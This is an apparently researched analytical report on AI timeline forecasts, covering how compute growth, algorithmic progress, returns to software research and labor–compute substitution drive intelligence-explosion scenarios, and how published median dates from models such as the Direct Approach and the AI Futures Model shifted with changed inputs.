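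The next table compares the study's assumption with the opposite assumption, that algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year (0.55 orders of magnitude) whatever happens to compute. In both cases, physical compute grows fourfold a year (0.60 orders of magnitude) for two years, and the milestone is six orders of magnitude away. These are illustrative calculations, not the study's results.

| Growth of physical compute after year 2 | Years to arrival if algorithms follow compute | Years to arrival if algorithms are unaffected |
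|---|---|---|
| Still fourfold a year | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Twofold a year | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 1.49-fold a year, from cheaper chips alone | 13.4 | 7.1 |

Halving the growth of compute delays the milestone by 3.2 years under the study's assumption, and by 1.1 years if the slowdown doesn't affect algorithmic progress. If compute stopped growing entirely, unaffected algorithmic progress would still reach the milestone after 8.7 years, while progress under the study's assumption would keep slowing down.

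The same arithmetic shortens the published delays. If OpenAI's compute growth falls to between a quarter and a half of its past rate and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the four-year delay shrinks to between 10 and 17 months, and the seven-year delay to between 1.5 and 2.5 years.

Spending ceilings also matter more under the study's assumption that algorithmic progress follows compute. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and the ceiling is ten times lower, a milestone that lies beyond the ceiling arrives 5.9 years later under that assumption, compared with 1.4 years later if algorithmic progress is unaffected.

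Neither extreme seems likely. Whitfill and his colleagues estimate that training runs use a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and a company would hardly use the other nine tenths for experiments if they contributed little. But Davidson concluded that extra research labor has already sped up progress about twofold without running short of compute. The answer depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute, and estimates by economists and AI researchers conflict.

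### The 2026 evidence on compute and algorithms

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes the later training stages as well as pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, but still considers compute an important foundation.

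Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that a run planned for January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, the largest runs are still growing.

These training runs are far below the spending ceiling. At the Direct Approach's 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, 10^26 operations cost $250 million, less than 1/600 of that model's median ceiling. Anthropic's total spending on compute is much larger. Josh You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026).

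Small training runs therefore don't show that algorithms improve without more compute. Anthropic's annualized spending rose about 90-fold while its algorithms were improving, and some of that money paid for experiments. The disclosure contradicts forecasts that measure progress by the size of the largest run, but it's compatible with the slowdown study, which also counts experiments. Showing that algorithms can improve without more experiment compute would take a period in which a company's experiment compute stopped growing while its algorithms kept improving, and no leading company seems to have had one.

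Tadepalli makes a related point about METR's report on Anthropic, which attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli counted that extra compute separately, AI's share fell below 50%.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's evidence on pretraining, the prediction error of its models on a fixed set of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

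Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, each further cut in the error takes more compute than the last. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in 2026 therefore implies that effective pretraining compute began growing more than seven times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude a year. The rates depend on the lowest error any model could reach on this code, and nobody has published that figure. If the minimum error were 0.5, the Direct Approach's scaling law would give a growth rate of about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year before 2026 and 1.4 since. If it were between 0.3 and 0.6, the recent rate would be about 0.8 to 2.

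That acceleration may be temporary. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computation it already had for a few larger runs. If so, a forecast that extends the 2026 rate would treat a one-time catch-up as a continuing trend.

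Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which the error on raw text doesn't measure. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, as philosopher Toby Ord worries it could be, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

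Epoch has tried to measure directly how much AI progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms, by comparing scores on its capabilities index with the training compute of leading models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this approach and estimates a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, algorithms would account for slightly more than half of progress. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, as McCandlish says they have for Claude, algorithms' true share is higher.

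A comparison between companies also suggests fast algorithmic progress. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that took less than a fifth as many. That would fit a gain of fivefold or more in about a year, although the two companies may differ in efficiency.

A forecaster who tracked only physical compute would have seen the frontier stand still or move backward over that year, and would have forecast the milestone too late. In a model that counts algorithms separately, the new evidence mostly shifts growth from physical compute to algorithms. The forecast date stays the same as long as compute keeps growing, but it becomes less sensitive to a slowdown in compute. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth, halving the growth rate of physical compute cuts the total growth rate by 30% when algorithms improve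 threefold a year and by 24% when they improve sixfold. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the cut is 50% in both cases.

### How long spending, chips and power can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, companies with a 20% share would double it in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

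That point may come sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. If the leading companies' capacity keeps growing fourfold a year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, around early 2029.

Continuing to grow fourfold after that would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, it still doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

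EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* reports that the research firm made the cut in November 2026 because of slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies, tighter financing and data center delays. If AI chips make up about half of the $1 trillion in spending expected for 2027, the new forecast implies that spending on them will grow only about 23% a year until 2030. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power sold annually would then grow about 1.8-fold a year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that it has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

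Power capacity has grown quickly so far. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 would take growth of 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly tripling in each of the previous two years. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so compute can grow faster than power. The delays that SemiAnalysis cited affect 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity, about as much as outside forecasters expect OpenAI or Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

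Growth in research compute could slow even if growth in total compute doesn't, because researchers and customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of AI-generated text is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, whereas most of the models assume that computation keeps getting cheaper.

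A slowdown around 2029 would come too late to affect the 2027 and 2028 dates that the AI Futures Project now forecasts, but it would delay later milestones. At the rates used above, an end to spending growth in 2029 would delay a milestone from 2032 to about 2034 if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and to about 2040 if it slows along with compute growth.

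## Returns to software research and its dependence on compute

The returns to software research, r, and the substitution parameter between research labor and experiment compute, ρ, determine how well algorithms could keep improving if compute growth slowed, and whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does the research itself.

### The research equation

Most takeoff models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

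growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. As in GATE's version, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is λ/β. When researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.

If a company doubles its research effort and keeps it there, progress speeds up at first. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, so progress gradually falls back to its old pace. Efficiency ends up 2^r times higher than it would have been. Sustained growth in efficiency therefore requires effort to keep growing.

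If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the effort can grow without any new spending. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

When r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and progress speeds up as efficiency rises. When r is below 1, the extra researchers don't make up for the problems getting harder, and progress fades.

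If λ = 1 and efficiency initially grows at a pace of one doubling every six months, a thousandfold gain takes five years at r = 1. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the same gain takes 32 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time than the last, and the gain takes 13 years.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but the size of the change also depends on λ. At r = 1.25, a thousandfold gain makes progress four times as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.7 times as fast if λ is 0.4.

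### Adding experiment compute

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. With L for research labor and C for experiment compute, both set to 1 at the start, effort becomes

E = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0 this becomes the formula from the first section, L^0.55 × C^0.45, which is where the weights come from. L now grows with software efficiency while C stays at 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when progress can keep accelerating under these conditions. If ρ is above zero, r still has to exceed 1. If ρ is zero, r times the exponent on labor has to exceed 1, so with these weights r must be above 1.8. If ρ is below zero, progress cannot accelerate indefinitely for any positive β, because compute sets a ceiling on effort. It could do so only if each discovery made the next one easier. They find that implausible,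 since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

The table shows illustrative calculations of the pace of progress after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, as a multiple of the starting pace, with λ = 1.

| r | No experiment compute needed | ρ = 0.61 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1.25 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

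At r = 1.25, the need for experiments turns a fourfold acceleration into a slowdown unless ρ is well above zero. Even at ρ = 0.61, progress slows until efficiency has risen sevenfold, then speeds up. At r = 2 and ρ = −0.15, progress speeds up by about 3%, then stops accelerating once efficiency has risen fourfold.

A value of ρ slightly below zero still allows a large burst of progress. At −0.15, the value in the AI Futures Model, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort 19-fold, and more labor alone can raise it at most about 200-fold. At ρ = −1, that limit is 2.2-fold.

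### Estimates of r

| Study | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
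| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The chess estimate has the best data. Erdil and his colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other four fields, they had only one figure for the total gain over a period of years, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. They combined that figure with a deliberately vague starting guess, so their estimates for those fields have wide ranges. *GATE* takes its default of 1.25 from this survey.

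A quicker way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% ÷ 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full fit. The method is accurate only when efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily for long enough.

Both of the 2026 estimates use this shortcut. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency figure is based mainly on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. Tadepalli chose this measure because the compute needed to run AI, rather than to train it, determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

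Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define effort more broadly, as staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. They assume that effort and efficiency both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. But they don't know the spending shares, and the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. If effort triples every year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r.

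Leaving out an input raises the estimated returns to software research. If experiment compute contributed to past progress and a researcher counts only staff, the gains from compute are attributed to the staff. This is a reason to discount the higher figures in the table when predicting what AI labor could do with compute fixed.

### Can labor replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily compute substitutes for staff. They assembled 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the compute used for research. If a company buys much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, then compute and staff are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when relative wages rise by 1%,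 and ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The first version, which counts raw compute, gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of 0.61. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a company could afford, and gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

The two versions reach opposite answers from the same history, in which companies shifted their spending from staff toward compute. The first version uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies were therefore moving toward the cheaper input, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. The second version uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest training run, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. On this measure, companies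 spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

Some evidence supports the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the result, but the result changes completely. The second version also has weaker data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

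They report that all their robustness tests agree with the main results, but one doesn't. When they calculate compute prices differently, the first version's σ falls to 0.89 (ρ = −0.12), which makes labor and compute mild complements. The standard error is about 0.1, so this estimate can't be distinguished from the borderline case of ρ = 0. It is also close to the ρ of −0.15 that the AI Futures Project uses.

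The result also depends on whether small experiments can predict what happens at full scale. If researchers can learn the same thing from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many using the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether progress can accelerate. It would matter if the advantage grew as AI researchers improved, since the number of useful experiments could then rise without more compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

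### How often simulations accelerate

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used Monte Carlo simulation to study what happens after AI takes over software research, with compute fixed. They let r, the returns to software research, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2 based on computer vision. They first estimated r from the fall in compute needed for the same performance, then raised the estimate because better software also makes AI more capable on the same compute. If r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which would put its median at 1.2, it exceeds 1 in about 58% of draws.

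Another input, how far software can improve before reaching its limits, affects the size of an explosion, whereas r determines whether one starts. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of this limit on interviews about how AI could become more efficient than the brain. In the comments on the study, Davidson accepted that the limit is far more uncertain than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would give more probability to very large explosions.

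Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough as well as become more efficient. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. Taking over more tasks isn't sufficient by itself, because it spreads the same AI workforce more thinly. The second condition has a central return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the efficiency return is only 1.07. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Progress never accelerates in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model has no experiment compute, so its overall figure of 49% is probably too high if experiments are a bottleneck.

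The AI Futures Project assumes the opposite, that coding is already abundant and experiments are scarce. In place of r, it uses the rate at which AI's research taste improves divided by the rate at which improvements get harder to find. This ratio is 0.79 at the December 2025 medians and exceeds 1 in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

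The shares fall from 58% to 49% to 38% as the conditions get stricter, but each also reflects the ranges its modelers chose. All three are close enough to half that modest changes to those ranges could change which outcome is more likely.

Cunningham and his colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to test whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain the pace of progress. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If r is 1, progress keeps its pace only if those seven points also triple research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which would not quite double research effort over seven points. They say the figure has been rising.

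They also give a second way to estimate the gain, which doesn't fit the first. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by an exponent between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures the value of better AI relative to more AI. For a gain of 9%, companies would have to spend 30% to 60% of their research budgets on running AI, and for a gain of 15%, at least half. The researchers think the actual share is still low, so either the reported speed-ups are exaggerated or the exponent is too small.

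Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the step AI can't improve.

### The pace after automation and the date before it

These inputs affect the date of full automation only through the help AI gives software research beforehand. If AI permanently doubles research effort, software efficiency ends up 1.7 times as high as it otherwise would be at r = 0.8, and 4 times as high at r = 2. The difference is 0.36 orders of magnitude, or less than four months of progress at the 1.2 orders of magnitude a year in the first section's example. A tenfold increase in effort would widen the difference to a year of progress. After full automation, the same change in r shortens the time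 needed for a thousandfold gain from 13 years to 17 months.

The effect of ρ depends even more on how much research labor grows. Doubling labor with experiment compute fixed raises effort 1.4-fold at ρ = −1 and 1.5-fold at ρ = 0.61, so the choice between these values hardly matters to a model of the early stages alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a leading company's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. With experiment compute still fixed, a thousandfold increase in labor raises effort 2.2-fold at ρ = −1 and about 380-fold at ρ = 0.61.

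Omitting diminishing returns can still distort the forecast date. The AI 2027 forecast implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, the growth rate of software efficiency would double permanently. Under the research equation, the growth rate would gradually fall back. Correcting this is one reason the AI Futures Model's dates are later.

The equation also omits constraints that make some very fast paces unrealistic. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so developers would have to rely on training that uses less compute or on repeated improvements to an existing model.

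Early automation and fast takeoffs tend to go together in the AI Futures Model, because some inputs increase AI's help with research both before and after automation. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo doubts that the correlation is real, because if automation comes later, companies will have accumulated far more compute and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

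## What changed inputs did to published medians

Modelers have revised their forecasts many times, and other people have run the models with their own numbers. These cases test the models' sensitivity with values that forecasters actually held. The table lists the main ones. Figures marked "rough" come from the formulas in earlier sections, not from the modelers.

| Forecast | Milestone | What changed | Old date | New date | Years attributed to each change |
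|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors with superforecasters' inputs | Transformative AI | Spending, chip prices, algorithms | 2050 | about 2090 | No split, but spending growth had the largest effect |
| Direct Approach with superforecasters' inputs | Transformative AI | Spending, algorithms | 2036 | 2065 | No split, but spending growth had the largest effect |
| Direct Approach with experts' inputs | Transformative AI | Spending, algorithms | 2036 | 2052 | No split, but spending growth had the largest effect |
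| Cotra's 2022 update | Transformative AI | Milestone, horizon, feedback, chip prices | 2050 | 2040 | Chip prices 4 (rough), the rest unknown |
| Epoch's changes to the Direct Approach | Transformative AI | Spending growth, algorithms, requirement | 2036 | 2029 | Spending growth 3, algorithms 0.5 (both rough), the rest unknown |
| Davidson's model with newer data | Full automation | Growth of compute and algorithms | 2040 | late 2020s or early 2030s | No split |
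| AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | Model structure and several inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 | Less help from AI 2, parameter estimates 1, compute and staff 1, experiment compute 1 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Doubling time, required horizon | late 2029 | mid-2028 | Doubling time 1, required horizon 0.3 (both rough) |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Doubling time | early 2032 | mid-2030 | Doubling time 1 (rough) |

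Of these forecasters, only the AI Futures Project has published a breakdown in years.

### The tournament's inputs in two models

In 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts spent several months exchanging arguments and making forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A few questions covered the cost of the largest training run, the price of computation and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar entered the answers into Epoch's and Cotra's models and kept the models' compute requirements unchanged.

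These were the inputs for the Direct Approach:

| Input | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34% to 91% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |

Epoch's ranges cover 80% of its distribution and the tournament's cover 90%, so the two sides disagreed more than the table shows. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38% with the superforecasters' inputs and to 49% with the experts' inputs.

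The same exercise delayed Cotra's median by about 40 years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also reports that the most aggressive end of the superforecasters' ranges gave a date of about 2065, 15 years later than Cotra's median, and the most conservative end gave a date after 2100.

Superforecasters expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, which was faster than Cotra had assumed and slower than Epoch had, so their forecast affected the two models in opposite ways. The faster progress did little to bring Cotra's date forward. When Hadshar lengthened the halving time to 2.7 years, because image classification may be an unusually easy target, the model's output barely changed. This is probably because Cotra limited algorithmic gains, and either rate would reach the limit well before 2090. After that, effective compute grows only through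 spending and cheaper chips, which at the superforecasters' rates add 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, or one order of magnitude every nine years.

Cotra and the tournament's forecasters disagreed about spending because they started from different figures. Many of the forecasters took the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Cotra started from what a leading company could afford in 2040, judging by its cash and market value, and worked backward to a growth rate.

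The forecasters themselves expected transformative AI even later. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, whereas the Direct Approach gives 53% with the forecasters' inputs.

### What happened to those inputs

Epoch's measurements now allow a comparison:

| Quantity | Superforecasters | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 0.6 years |
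| Price of computation halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Computation needed for a given result halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 to 0.6 years |

The measured column converts the growth rates from earlier sections. Everyone forecast slower growth than was measured. The superforecasters were furthest off on spending, the input that had changed both models' results the most.

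The superforecasters predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. At the superforecasters' growth rate, the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4's computation would have cost about $1.25 billion at the Direct Approach's 2023 prices, or roughly $560 million after adjusting for two years of chip improvements. Developers therefore seem to have passed the superforecasters' 2050 level by 2025. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 was much closer.

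The experts' inputs gave an earlier date than the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups forecast about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, across all the tournament's subjects.

### Revisions that followed new measurements

The rerun of Davidson's model is the clearest test of new data, because the equations stayed the same. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gave 2040 with Davidson's settings and gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the faster growth of compute and algorithms seen since. John Crox's similar rerun gave 2030.

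A rough calculation gives about the same answer. In the best-guess run, effective compute grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year until AI could do 20% of tasks, then by 0.8. With the threshold still at 10^36 operations, raising the early rate to Epoch's measured 1.03 and the later rate by the same amount puts 20% automation in 2029 and full automation in 2032.

Epoch changed several inputs of the Direct Approach in 2023, and Epoch AI's change log gives the dates:

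- On July 31 it replaced its staff's estimate of algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, with one based on computer vision. The new range was 0.21 to 0.65.
- On the same day it changed how the model treats the requirement, to allow for the method giving an upper bound.
- On August 23 it fixed a bug that produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations.
- On October 20 it raised spending growth from 34%–91% a year to 146%–246%, and algorithmic progress to 0.24–0.78.

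In October, Epoch changed its range for spending growth. It had fitted the old range to the largest training runs, but decided that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide. The growth rate measured since then, about 250% a year, is slightly above the top of the new range.

The published median moved from 2036 in Hadshar's tests to 2033 in Convergence Analysis' 2024 article and 2029 in Epoch's current results. By the rough calculation used earlier for this model, the October change to spending growth brings the date forward by about three years, and the change to algorithms by about half a year. Together, these changes account for about half of the seven-year shift.

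The published record isn't enough to attribute the rest of the change to particular inputs. Hadshar's post gives Epoch's default range for algorithms as 0.21 to 0.65 in one table and 0.35 to 0.75 in another, with a median of 2036 beside both, so it is unclear whether that median came before or after the July changes. This matters because the upper-bound adjustment moves the median by about six years. The move from 2033 to 2029 is also hard to explain. The log lists no change after October 2023 that would make the date earlier. In January 2024 Epoch began including simulations in which transformative AI doesn't arrive this century, which would make the median slightly later. Convergence Analysis may have used an older version of the model.

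The AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, also kept the model's structure. The previous December, Kokotajlo had written that the forecast would shorten if time horizons kept growing at the recent pace, though he thought a slowdown more likely. The growth continued, so the update cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The group had added three AI systems to its data and switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

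The model's published tests, covered in the section on the AI Futures Model, give a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Changing the doubling time by half a month moved the forecast by about four months, so cutting it by 1.5 months brings the forecast forward by about a year. Each doubling of the required horizon moved the forecast by about two months, so lowering the requirement from three years to one, or 1.6 doublings, brings it forward by another three or four months. Together these changes account for about 15 or 16 months of a revision of roughly 18.

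Lifland's forecast moved by about as much, although the doubling time changed less and the required horizon did not change. The original wait was longer, at nearly six years, so an 18% shorter doubling time cuts it by about a year. The remaining six months or so must come from the new data or from Lifland's judgment.

METR measures doubling times, but nobody has measured the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo shortened that required horizon because of an impression of how capable Opus 4.6 was, and the model's measured horizon had already lowered the doubling time. Counting Opus 4.6 twice would be justified if it was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, which is roughly what Kokotajlo seems to have thought.

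### Cotra's update of 2022

Two years after the original report, Cotra moved the median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Cotra listed these reasons, roughly in order of importance:

1. AI that automates most AI research would be transformative, so it need not do nearly everything that remote workers do.
2. Such an AI wouldn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so training on short tasks was more likely to be enough.
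3. A language model scaled up to about the size of a brain deserved its own anchor, with a training horizon of about one subjective second.
4. Investment in research would grow as AI became more useful, and AI would do some of the research.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale.
6. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.
7. Computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than the report assumed.

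Only the last reason came with an estimate of its size. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists its three parts. The original report priced an older chip when a newer one was two to three times as powerful, used rental prices when large companies paid two to three times less, and assumed that developers kept chips busy a third of the time when they had since reached about half. Cotra multiplied the three corrections (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). With the original report's growth rates, this brings the medium-horizon date forward by about four years, from 2047 to 2043. The other six reasons, and a few smaller ones for later dates, have to account for the remaining six years.

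The size of this correction now looks doubtful. At the new price, a $1 billion run in 2025 would have performed 3.8 × 10^27 operations, about eight times as many as Grok 4's training run. The original report's figure of 4 × 10^26 was nearly right. Cotra had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, which partly offsets the overestimate, but the four-year shift comes from the price change alone.

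The third reason's effect on the compute requirement is easier to calculate than its effect on the median. Under Cotra's formula, reducing the horizon from 32 subjective seconds to one lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, but how much that moves the median depends on the weight of the new anchor.

Cotra also interpreted some evidence in the opposite direction from other forecasters. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law showed that developers had been using too little training data for models of a given size. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model from the brain and then estimates how much data it needs, so needing more data raises the compute requirement. The Direct Approach fixes the loss instead, so a more efficient scaling law lowers the requirement. One reader likewise thought the finding could only make AI arrive sooner, since developers had found a way to reach the same loss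 with less compute. The structure of a forecasting model can therefore determine whether new evidence moves its date earlier or later.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The largest revision with a published breakdown, the five-year delay from the AI 2027 time-horizon model to the AI Futures Model, went in the opposite direction from most of the others. The next table sorts the AI Futures Project's breakdown by the kind of change:

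| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year | Partly data |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | about 2 years | Structure, including a bug |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | about 1 year | Judgment about the future |
| Counting experiment compute | about 1 year | Structure |

Only 0.6 of the five years comes directly from a measurement, which showed that AI's horizon at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old inputs predicted. Even that 0.6 depends on the choice of measure, because the comparison uses only the 80% figures and Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50% success.

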